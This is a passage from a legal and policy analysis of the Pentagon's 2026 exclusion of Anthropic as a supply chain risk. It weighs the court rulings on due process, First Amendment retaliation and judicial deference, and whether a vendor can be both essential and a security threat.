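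The file should then address each alternative. Officials might reject more testing because it cannot find a hidden change, and reject keeping the old version because it lacks a capability a particular mission requires. They should estimate how long changing vendors would take and explain why ordinary contract terms could not keep the model out of sensitive subcontracts. They also need to define what the exclusion covers. A restriction inside a targeting model may justify excluding that model from weapons, but does not automatically justify banning the use of the same company's model to summarize public documents.

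The file for a Section 4713 action also needs to include the notice to the provider, the provider's response, and the agency's answer to each important factual point. If the provider says it cannot access a deployed model, an engineer should check the claim. If the agency cannot wait for the response, the file should identify the operation or purchase that makes the matter urgent and explain what could go wrong within the next 30 days. Congress should receive the same discussion of alternatives, in classified form if necessary.

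A file for compelling the provider would be much shorter. It would have to contain only the written determination for the military program and a valid rated order that identifies the model, the amount of service and the delivery date. Because the provider may reject an order whose terms it does not regularly offer, the Pentagon should also keep evidence of what the provider already sells and on what terms.

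### An adequate file on a compute provider

For a cloud company, the assessment has to focus more on physical and operational control than on training. Officials should record who can shut down the service and how quickly, who can reach the machines, and where the data centers and their chips come from. They should also record past outages and any threats to suspend service, with the company's explanation. An outage after a storm is evidence of a weak backup system, but it does not suggest that anyone would interfere deliberately.

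The file should also list every model and military system that depends on the company. Officials should estimate how long each model developer would take to move to another cloud company and whether those companies have enough free capacity.

The Pentagon would also have different alternatives to excluding a cloud company. It could keep a second company on standby, move sensitive systems to its own data centers, restrict which employees have access, or require a long notice period before any suspension. The Pentagon would have difficulty showing that it needed to exclude the first company if a second could take over within an hour. But if the move would take nine months and the first company had threatened to cut off an active operation, a standby contract might not provide a replacement in time.

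To compel the same company to provide capacity, the Pentagon would need the program determination and a rated order with the number of accelerators, the rental period and the date the accelerators must be ready. It should keep a calculation of how many the program needs, because it may not use the rating to obtain more. The company should keep its capacity schedule and a record of how it chose which customers to displace.

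## Constitutional limits and judicial deference

An agency can follow every step of an exclusion statute and still violate the Constitution. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department had followed the designation statute when it labeled the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, a terrorist organization, but had denied the group due process. Anthropic also claimed a denial of due process under the Fifth Amendment, and it claimed that the government had punished it for its speech in violation of the First Amendment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted both claims in August, but the D.C. Circuit majority rejected both in September.

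### What a contractor can lose

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. No company has a constitutional right to a government contract, so Anthropic had to show it had lost something else. It relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which the government deprives someone of liberty if it damages their reputation and takes away a benefit they have a legal right to.

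In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this idea to a law that let officials publicly post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. The posting disgraced people and changed what they could legally buy. A supplier must likewise show harm to both its reputation and its legal status. If the Pentagon quietly lets a contract run out, the supplier has suffered neither harm. If an official calls the supplier untrustworthy on television but still lets it bid, the supplier has suffered only harm to its reputation.

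In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled on a challenge by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, to its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The court found that the label both hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. It treated losing the chance to compete for government work on equal terms as the typical example of a change in legal status.

The California court reached the same conclusion about Anthropic. The government argued that the company had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue grew in the spring. The court gave this little weight because its own injunction had blocked the measures by then. It also rejected the argument that some agencies had been slow to comply, because the question was what Trump and Hegseth had ordered.

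The reputational harm is slightly harder to show under Section 4713. The California court relied partly on Section 3252's use of the word "adversary" to label a supplier, and Section 4713 does not use that word. But few customers would notice the difference, because under both laws the government calls a company a risk to national security. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's claim because of the process the company received, not because it had no interest at stake.

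### When notice must come first

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process the Constitution requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of the extra procedure.

The D.C. Circuit has turned this general test into a fairly specific rule for national security labels. Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the organization before imposing the label, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and allow at least a written reply. As the California court recounts, the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to the NCRI in 2001, to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI) in 2010, and to Hesai in 2026. The first two cases concerned terrorist designations, so the rule already covers accusations more serious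 than the one against Anthropic.

The rule places little burden on an agency, which does not have to hold an oral hearing or hand over secrets. When an accusation is technical, even one exchange of letters can prevent a mistake. In the California court's view, advance notice would have been valuable mainly because Michael mistakenly believed that Anthropic could disable Claude.

The government replied that Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, or sue. The court held that remedies after the fact are enough only if the government has a strong justification for not providing due process beforehand.

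Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 told Anthropic only that the Pentagon objected to its terms. The Pentagon might also argue that the ultimatum was notice, since it gave the company three days to respond. But according to the undisputed account of the meeting where he delivered it, Hegseth did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, so the company had no security accusation to rebut.

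### What counts as urgent

The standard example of urgency is freezing the money of a suspected terrorist group, which might move it if the government gave warning first. In the PMOI case, the D.C. Circuit said the government must show that earlier notice would "impinge upon the security and other foreign policy goals" of the United States. The government therefore has to explain what harm the warning, or the wait for a reply, would cause, and cannot rely on the seriousness of the alleged threat alone.

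Warning Anthropic would not have helped it do harm, because it already knew that Hegseth might designate it and it could not access the models the Pentagon was using. The government's better argument is about delay, since forces at war would need new versions of Claude. The California court answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could have declined to install one while Anthropic prepared its reply.

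The court expected many designations under Section 3252 to be constitutional without advance notice, because the government could show an emergency or because the target was a foreign actor with no due process rights. It also included hostile parties that do not rely significantly on federal contracts. That leaves some doubt about whether a small American AI company with no government business must get notice, even though the label might harm it as much as it would a federal contractor.

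### A hearing afterward

The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had received due process because the Pentagon "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then gave it a fair chance to object. The government had a stronger due process case here than in California because Anthropic eventually saw the supporting materials and responded to them under Section 4713, whereas it never got a hearing over Trump's and Hegseth's posts. A court could therefore find the Section 4713 process adequate and still hold that the posts violated due process.

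But the exclusion took effect before the Pentagon had considered Anthropic's response. By April 8, according to the D.C. Circuit, the department had canceled its contracts with the company, begun removing Claude and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Hegseth did not decide on Anthropic's objections until June 3.

The rule from the NCRI case has almost no effect if a prompt and fair hearing afterward is always enough. If such a hearing is enough only in an emergency, the court had to find an emergency. In April the same panel had listed the meaning of an urgent national security interest among the case's "novel and difficult questions". The majority's summary of its due process ruling relies on the speed and fairness of the later process, not on any danger in waiting. This reasoning is the weakest part of its constitutional analysis and is hard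 to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court decided five weeks earlier. It would be odd if a company on a list of Chinese military companies had a stronger right to advance notice than an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The elements of retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against someone for protected speech. The two courts agreed on most of Anthropic's retaliation claim.

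| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic engage in protected speech? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the government's action harmful enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the speech cause the action? | Yes | No |
| Which actions did the court review? | The two posts, the agencies' compliance and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 exclusion |

In California, the government argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation were not protected speech. The court rejected this, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a union's bargaining with a government can involve matters of great public concern. Anthropic was discussing how far the government should go in using AI for surveillance and killing, which is a public question even if it arises in one company's contract.

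The courts approached causation differently. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in the government's action. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. Suppose an agency drops a contractor who has missed deadlines and also criticized the agency in a newspaper. If the criticism was a substantial factor, the agency has to prove that it would have dropped the contractor for the missed deadlines alone, not just that it could have. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, so it had no reason to ask what the Pentagon would have done otherwise.

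Courts give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), they weigh the speech against the government's interest in running its operations well. The California court declined to use this test because a customer cannot forbid other companies to deal with a supplier. It added that Anthropic would win even under *Pickering* because the measures went far beyond any security need the government had shown. The test fits a Section 4713 exclusion better, since that exclusion is closer to an ordinary customer's decision about its own supply chain.

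### The public statements

Anthropic's most vivid evidence was officials' written statements about it. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth wrote of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". Both accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military.

The California court read "strong-arm" as a complaint about public pressure. Anthropic had not obviously strong-armed anyone in private, since the talks had been polite and the company had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. The court also saw no reason to announce the penalty on social media before the formal process began, except to make an example of a critic.

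In the passage reprinted by Reason, the D.C. Circuit majority instead read Hegseth's post as part of a contract dispute, pointing to his demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose and his complaint about a "veto power" over military operations. It considered the insults rhetorical flourishes and wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis for judging" whether the executive has acted lawfully.

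Both readings are plausible. Trump's post also complained about Anthropic's terms of service, and an official may insult a company while dropping it for a lawful reason. Michael's memorandum is better evidence than either post because its purpose was to record the department's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and cited its chief executive's public statements as grounds for distrust. The memorandum makes it hard to conclude that the company's speech played no part in the Section 3252 designation.

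If the government appeals to the Ninth Circuit, it can cite that court's decision in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). The Ninth Circuit found that hostile remarks in talking points issued with an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the president would have issued the order anyway. The California court distinguished the case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the challenged actions themselves.

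### Refusal or criticism

The D.C. Circuit majority relied heavily on the timeline. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's essay in January. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its final demand.

The California court drew a different conclusion from much the same events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing distrust. Hegseth first mentioned a supply chain designation after the dispute had reached the press, and the government announced the penalties one day after Amodei's public statement of February 26.

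That last fact proves little, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticized the Pentagon's demand in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is more informative. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept all lawful uses. According to the court's summary of Heck's account, the threat did not depend on whether the company stopped talking to reporters. This suggests that the Pentagon would still have excluded a company that refused quietly, but not one that signed despite criticizing the Pentagon.

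The California court thought that signing would not have protected Anthropic. The government had argued in its briefs that the company might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and the court treated this as a concession. That inference is weak, because Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4, and the court thought the Pentagon might have quietly reached one after punishing Anthropic in public. If so, the contract term mattered a lot.

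The court's reasoning was stronger on the breadth of the measures. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using it or why a defense contractor could not do unrelated business with the company. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial factor in the measures, the government had to prove that it would have imposed them anyway. The government could argue that the broader measures were also meant to make Anthropic sign, since Hegseth had included them in his ultimatum, but it offered no evidence that national security required measures so broad.

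### Whether both courts can be right

The two rulings are partly compatible because the courts reviewed different actions. Hegseth may have excluded Anthropic from Pentagon technology for refusing a contract term and banned its private dealings with contractors to punish it for its criticism. The D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on that ban or on Trump's instruction to other agencies.

This explanation is weaker for the two formal designations. Hegseth made both on March 3, at the end of the same dispute, and he is unlikely to have had a retaliatory motive for only one of them. The California court considered all the measures together, as the government agreed it should, so the language of the posts also counted against the Section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the Section 4713 exclusion by itself.

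The evidence best supports a mixed explanation, in which Anthropic's refusal was probably enough to make the Pentagon exclude it and its public criticism probably made the punishment broader and more public. On that view, the D.C. Circuit majority reached a defensible result on the Section 4713 exclusion but went too far in finding no causal connection. The California court was right about the broader measures, but its finding on the Section 3252 designation is open to question. To uphold the designation, an appeals court would have to reject both that finding and the California court's other grounds, including its reading of the statute.

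### The April 8 order

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, a decision that has become a leading example of judicial deference in the dispute. A court considering such a request weighs how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how a suspension would affect the other side and the public. The D.C. Circuit relied on the harm to the challenger and the effects on others, without assessing the challenger's chance of winning or deciding whether the exclusion was lawful.

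The court accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm, since the company might be unable to recover its losses if it won. But the court described the harm as mainly financial and doubted that it was large. Amodei had said that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that Claude was second in the app store after the public took the company's side.

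The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. They did not want to make the Pentagon "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor," particularly one that had barred uses the department considered essential and whose chief executive had accused the department of lying.

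The order exaggerated what a suspension would have done. Thirteen days earlier, the California court had issued an injunction that expressly left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another model, and the D.C. Circuit could have done the same. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* distinguished lifting the designation from forcing the government to use Claude, though it defended the judges' caution. A suspension would have taken away the Pentagon's power under Section 4713 to keep Anthropic out of its contractors' work. Losing that power in wartime would have done real harm, but less than making soldiers depend on a supplier their commanders distrust.

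The judges also gave little weight to the First Amendment harm because Anthropic had not shown that the case had chilled its own speech. This approach disadvantages a company that keeps speaking despite a penalty, even if other companies stay quiet because of it. In California, 38 people who work in AI had warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A court could consider such harm as part of the public interest, but the April order discussed the public interest only in terms of military operations.

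All three judges joined the order, including Judge Henderson, who voted in September to set the exclusion aside. A judge can reasonably defer to the military for a few months while the court studies a hard question and then conclude that the military broke the law. The panel also expedited the case and ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. The panel had evidently not yet accepted the Pentagon's technical claims.

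### What a court can defer to

The case for deference is that judges know less than the Pentagon about military risk and are not held responsible for a failed operation. Thayer argued in his brief that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view in September, concluding that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

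Accountability to voters is a strong reason to let the Pentagon choose its own AI vendor, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. But members of Congress are also accountable to voters, so accountability is a weaker reason to let the Pentagon label a vendor a security risk without the findings Congress required.

The main argument against deferring to the government is that a court needs a reasoned finding to defer to. The appropriate degree of deference also depends on the type of question. The Pentagon may be better placed than a judge to predict how likely Anthropic is to build new restrictions into its next model. But an engineer can check whether Anthropic is able to shut down a model already running on a military system, and courts must decide whether the Constitution allows the government to punish a company for criticizing it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*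 (2010), the Supreme Court respected the government's judgment about the dangers of helping terrorist groups, but said that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which the D.C. Circuit cited in April, helps both sides. The Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite hostile statements by the president, which supports the D.C. Circuit majority's decision to look past Hegseth's insults. But the Court also relied on the fact that several agencies had reviewed the security practices of countries around the world before the president acted, whereas Michael wrote his four pages after Hegseth had announced the result.

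In California, the government's main remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. A court cannot easily test that claim, and an official could make it about any critic. At oral argument, the court asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. In its March ruling, excerpted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the court had rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

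Still, a demand for reasoned findings can go too far. Officials in wartime often have to act on incomplete information, and a judge who insists on proof of a future danger may get it only after someone is hurt. The Pentagon also cited more than distrust. Michael's claim about disabling Claude was mistaken, but he had also warned that a new version might contain a hard-to-detect change by the vendor. The D.C. Circuit majority could fairly defer to his judgment that this was a risk. But he gave the court no reasoning to defer to on why the Pentagon's own tests could not manage that risk.

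## Can one firm be both essential and a threat?

Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum made two threats that seem to contradict each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger. According to Venable, some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that the threats were "directly in conflict with each other".

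The objection matters in court because a judge can set aside a decision whose stated reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. The argument has five steps:

1. The government compels a company to supply a product only if it needs the product and considers it safe enough to use.
2. It excludes a company as a supply chain risk only if it considers the company's product dangerous to have in its systems.
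3. The same product cannot be safe enough to use and too dangerous to have at the same time.
4. An official who threatens both measures therefore does not believe one of the findings he claims to be ready to make.
5. If he goes on to make one of them, a court has reason to suspect a pretext.

### Testing the premises

None of the findings required for a rated order concerns safety, but sensible officials would compel a company to supply a product only if they believed it was safe. No commander, for example, would order a targeting tool from a company he expected to sabotage it. Compulsion would also make sabotage more likely, because a company forced to act against its principles has more reason to tamper with its product than a willing supplier does.

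Exclusion presupposes only a risk of future interference, so the government can exclude a product that may work perfectly today. The risk also depends on where the government uses the product. A model might be acceptable for finding bugs in public software, where engineers check every fix, but unacceptable inside a missile. An agency could sincerely want the model for one job and exclude it from the other. Hegseth did not make this distinction when he threatened to cut Anthropic off from the whole government.

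More importantly, the premise that one product cannot be both essential and a threat ignores the terms on which the product is supplied. A rated order of the kind Hegseth described would have given the Pentagon Claude without usage restrictions, while exclusion would have ended its use of Claude with those restrictions. An official could threaten both without contradiction if he most wanted Claude for all lawful uses but preferred having no Claude to having it with Anthropic's restrictions.

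That ranking makes sense only if the danger came from the contract terms. In California, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, told the court in March that the company might go beyond objecting and "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. An official who feared sabotage would not want to compel Anthropic, because the company would still train the next version and would now have a grievance. The two threats are consistent with a dispute over terms but hard to reconcile with that fear.

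It is also uncertain whether Hegseth's threats show that the designation was a pretext. He presented the Defense Production Act as an alternative to designation, so he never claimed that both findings were true at once, and he may have been bluffing about one of them. But he offered to drop the designation if Anthropic signed, so the security finding needs some explanation of how signing would remove the risk.

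### When dependence is the danger

The main reply to the inconsistency argument is that a supplier can be a threat because it is essential. The more the military depends on a supplier, the more harm that supplier can do by withholding its product. If the military cannot operate without the product, the supplier's control over it is a risk in itself. A government might then reasonably secure its supply first and replace the supplier later. How well this reply works depends on the supplier, as three hypothetical cases show.

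#### A sole supplier under foreign ownership

Suppose one American factory makes a chip that every interceptor missile needs, and a company controlled by a hostile government buys the factory's owner. The Pentagon needs 18 months to get a second factory working. It could place rated orders for those 18 months, inspect the chips as they arrive, help pay for the new factory under Title III, and exclude the owner from new missile designs.

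The Pentagon would be compelling and excluding the same company on the same day, for good reasons. It would still need evidence that someone might tamper with the chips, because Section 4713 does not allow an agency to exclude an otherwise qualified source solely because it is foreign-owned. It would also have to accept some danger during the 18 months, since inspectors may miss a well-hidden flaw, but that might be less dangerous than having no interceptors.

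#### A cloud company that hosts most military work

Suppose a cloud company runs 70 percent of the military's computing work and threatens to suspend service in a contract dispute. If the Pentagon can move five percentage points of that work each month, it needs 14 months to leave. Excluding the company immediately would cause the outage the Pentagon is trying to avoid. The Pentagon would do better to place a rated order for continued service, give the company no new work, and move the most sensitive systems first.

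This plan works because the company is openly holding out for better terms, and the prospect of an injunction or criminal penalties gives it a strong reason to keep the service running. The same order would do little to restrain a company that secretly worked for an enemy, since it could appear to obey while tampering with the system. Compelling a supplier and then replacing it is therefore a poor response when the government suspects sabotage and the supplier can still alter its product.

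#### A model with several substitutes

The reply is weakest when the government can buy a similar product elsewhere. If other companies' models can do the same work, a provider that refuses a contract term has little lasting power over the military. Anthropic was close to this position. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and its GenAI.mil platform already offered models from Google and OpenAI.

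But a customer can have substitutes and still depend on its current supplier for a few months. The Washington Examiner reported that the military used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System and relied on it heavily for targeting in the war with Iran. It also reported that Claude allowed American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even with substitutes available, commanders could not replace such an important tool overnight.

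That dependence would have justified a rated order for continued access while the Pentagon moved to another vendor, but Hegseth threatened an order for Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon did not need unrestricted access to get through a transition, and Amodei had already offered to help with one. Dependence therefore explains why the Pentagon kept using Claude after the designation much better than it explains the ultimatum.

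### What the government did next

Officials' later conduct can be evidence of whether they believed their own findings. In Anthropic's case, the government's conduct is more consistent with a fear of future restrictions than with a fear of sabotage.

#### Six more months of Claude

Trump and Hegseth both allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six months. In its March request to suspend the exclusion, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it.

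The government had a sensible reason for a transition period, since removing Claude during a war could have put soldiers at risk. Someone worried only about the next version of Claude could also reasonably keep using the current one.

Michael's original memorandum made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. If the Pentagon believed this, it took a grave risk by relying on Claude for targeting during a war. Officials might have judged that removing Claude immediately was even riskier, but the memorandum did not compare the two risks.

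#### The March 4 email

Michael's March 4 email to Amodei is harder to explain. Responding to Anthropic's latest draft, he wrote that the two sides were "very close". He appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". Two days earlier, he had called the supply chain risk "fully mature" and "unacceptable" in his memorandum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the two documents difficult to reconcile.

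The email suggests that Michael thought better contract terms could make Anthropic an acceptable supplier, which fits a dispute over control but not a belief that the company was an enemy. Governments negotiate with people they distrust, and a contract can include safeguards such as inspections, but this disagreement was about permitted uses. A promise to allow all lawful uses would not have stopped a dishonest company from hiding something in its next model.

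#### Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the California court, the company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and the court's order describes the discussions as "productive and constructive."

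According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. If the reports were correct, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was installing the model while the Pentagon as a whole was excluding the company under Section 4713. The phase-out does not explain this, because it was meant to give offices time to stop using Anthropic's products.

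The civilian agencies' interest in Mythos is less surprising. After the March injunction, the administration removed the "stigmatizing labels" and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Those steps responded to a court decision, so they do not show that the administration had come to trust Anthropic. But the injunction did not require any agency to adopt a new model.

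The government could have argued that Mythos posed less risk in this work than Claude did in weapons, since engineers can test each software flaw a model finds, but it gave the California court no evidence to explain the difference. The Mythos work also began after the March designations, so it is weak evidence of what Hegseth believed when he made them. It is more relevant to his June 3 decision to keep the Section 4713 exclusion, because by then the government had worked with Anthropic on Mythos for weeks.

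In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic for a different reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models worldwide and to all foreign nationals, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy them. Because the danger he described came from the models' users, his order shows that a government can consider a product both valuable and dangerous without accusing its maker of sabotage.

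#### The end of use in September

In September, roughly when the six-month period ended, the Pentagon reportedly said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Maven. The department had kept a supplier it distrusted until it could manage without it, which is the course recommended in the dependence reply.

This supports the government's claim that it wanted to end its reliance on Anthropic. It does not show why, since an agency that wanted to punish a critic would also follow through. It also weakens the case for compulsion, because if the Pentagon could replace Claude in about six months, Claude was hard to give up quickly but not essential in the long run.

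### How the courts used this evidence

The California court treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence of motive. It reasoned that applying the Act to Anthropic would have meant the company was essential to national security and not a threat to it. The court found that the threat to use the Act, together with the March 4 email and the work on Mythos, was inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

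The court's conclusion was about sabotage, the danger that Section 3252 covers as the court reads it, and the evidence on that question is strong. The court did not need the broader claim that no product can be both necessary and dangerous. The threat of compulsion is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because Hegseth never carried it out and the Act does not require a finding that a company is essential. The email is stronger because Michael wrote both it and the memorandum it seems to contradict.

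The D.C. Circuit majority explained the Pentagon's behavior differently. In the passage on retaliation that Reason reprinted, Judge Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". The passage does not mention Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it addresses the inconsistency argument only indirectly.

The indirect answer is reasonable. If the Pentagon wanted Claude but not Anthropic's restrictions, it could threaten compulsion, keep negotiating and then exclude the company, all for the same reason, so the sequence can be explained without pretext. But this defense works only if refusing a contract term can support a finding of supply chain risk, as the majority held under Section 4713. It does not help the government under Section 3252 as the California court read it.

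### What other vendors can expect

The majority's explanation makes the government's conduct look more consistent, but it also gives other companies more reason to worry. If a failed negotiation can lead to a security finding, a vendor that refuses a term may lose much more than the contract being negotiated.

Bot Mutiny quotes Judge Henderson's description of the choice facing Anthropic's presumed replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Even a company that has already accepted all lawful uses could face this choice if the Pentagon later made a new demand, such as that the company retrain its model to stop refusing certain requests.

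The threat of exclusion can put a provider under heavy financial pressure. Suppose a model provider earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $900 million from contractors that use its model in Pentagon work. Refusing a term in an ordinary negotiation puts the $100 million at risk, but the full $1 billion is at risk if the refusal could lead to a Section 4713 exclusion. If the government also threatens a rated order, the provider may have to supply the model anyway, at least until a court rules.

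According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. That is an exaggeration, because the Pentagon must still make written findings and report to Congress. But these requirements will not restrain the Pentagon much if courts accept findings as brief as those it made about Anthropic.

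The problem extends beyond AI. Lawfare pointed out that the government's description of the risk, an outside vendor that has continuous access and can push updates, fits most vendor-hosted software, including cloud storage. It fits those products better than it fits Claude, since Anthropic had no access to the models the Pentagon was running. In its brief, the government also defined an "adversary" under Section 3252 as any "opponent in a contest, conflict, or dispute". The California court rejected such a broad use of Section 3252, but Section 4713 does not require an agency to find an adversary.

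CCIA warned that the D.C. Circuit had turned the 2018 act into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government buyers. In California, trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

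These accounts come from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they do not measure how many companies have left defense work. Some competitors moved closer to the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of Hegseth's post. The early effect therefore seems to be that large AI companies are accepting the Pentagon's terms rather than leaving the market. One would expect this if Henderson is right, but also if those companies had no objection to the terms.

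### Who should control a military tool

Supporters of the government see pressure on vendors as a proper result of democratic control. Thayer wants accountable officials to decide how wars are fought, and objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic accepted, in Amodei's statement of February 26, that the Pentagon makes military decisions and private companies do not. The disagreement was about whether a seller makes a military decision when it limits how its product may be used. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, it can still carry out an operation that the seller's limits rule out, so the seller has not vetoed anything. If no substitute exists, the seller's refusal may stop the operation, and Thayer's description becomes accurate.

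Thayer is also right that a vendor gains power as the military builds its product into more systems. A restriction that matters little when the Pentagon signs a contract can become a serious problem two years later. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by settling the terms before it relies on a product and by keeping a second vendor ready. It knew about Anthropic's restrictions from the beginning.

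The argument for democratic control supports compulsion better than it supports exclusion. If a lawful operation depends on a product that only one company makes, excluding the company does not give the military what it needs. A rated order might, and Congress authorized such orders for cases where defense needs should come before a supplier's preferences. Exclusion helps once the military has a replacement, but by then the old supplier no longer has a veto, so the agency needs another reason to call it dangerous.

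### Separating the two powers

H.R. 7688, the pending House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would narrow the government's power to compel vendors by requiring officials to connect a rated order to a declared emergency or disaster. That limit would not change what counts as a supply chain risk. Officials could still threaten a vendor with exclusion at any time, and with both exclusion and a rated order during an emergency.

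If Congress let the power to issue rated orders lapse on December 11, vendors would face only the threat of exclusion, and the apparent contradiction would disappear. But the government would lose the power that is more useful when the military needs continued deliveries, as in the case of the sole chip supplier.

Congress could address the overlap by specifying that openly refusing a contract term is not, by itself, a supply chain risk. That would protect a vendor in Anthropic's position. The rule would need an exception for a company that threatens to cut off a service it has already promised. Otherwise, the Pentagon could not exclude the cloud company in the earlier example.

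Congress could also require an agency that excludes a supplier after threatening or using compulsion against it to explain in the exclusion notice why it now considers the supplier dangerous and how long it will keep using the product. An agency that really depends on the supplier could easily answer by listing the systems that rely on it and the date by which it expects to replace each one. The requirement would be harder to enforce when the threat was made only in a private meeting, as Hegseth's was.
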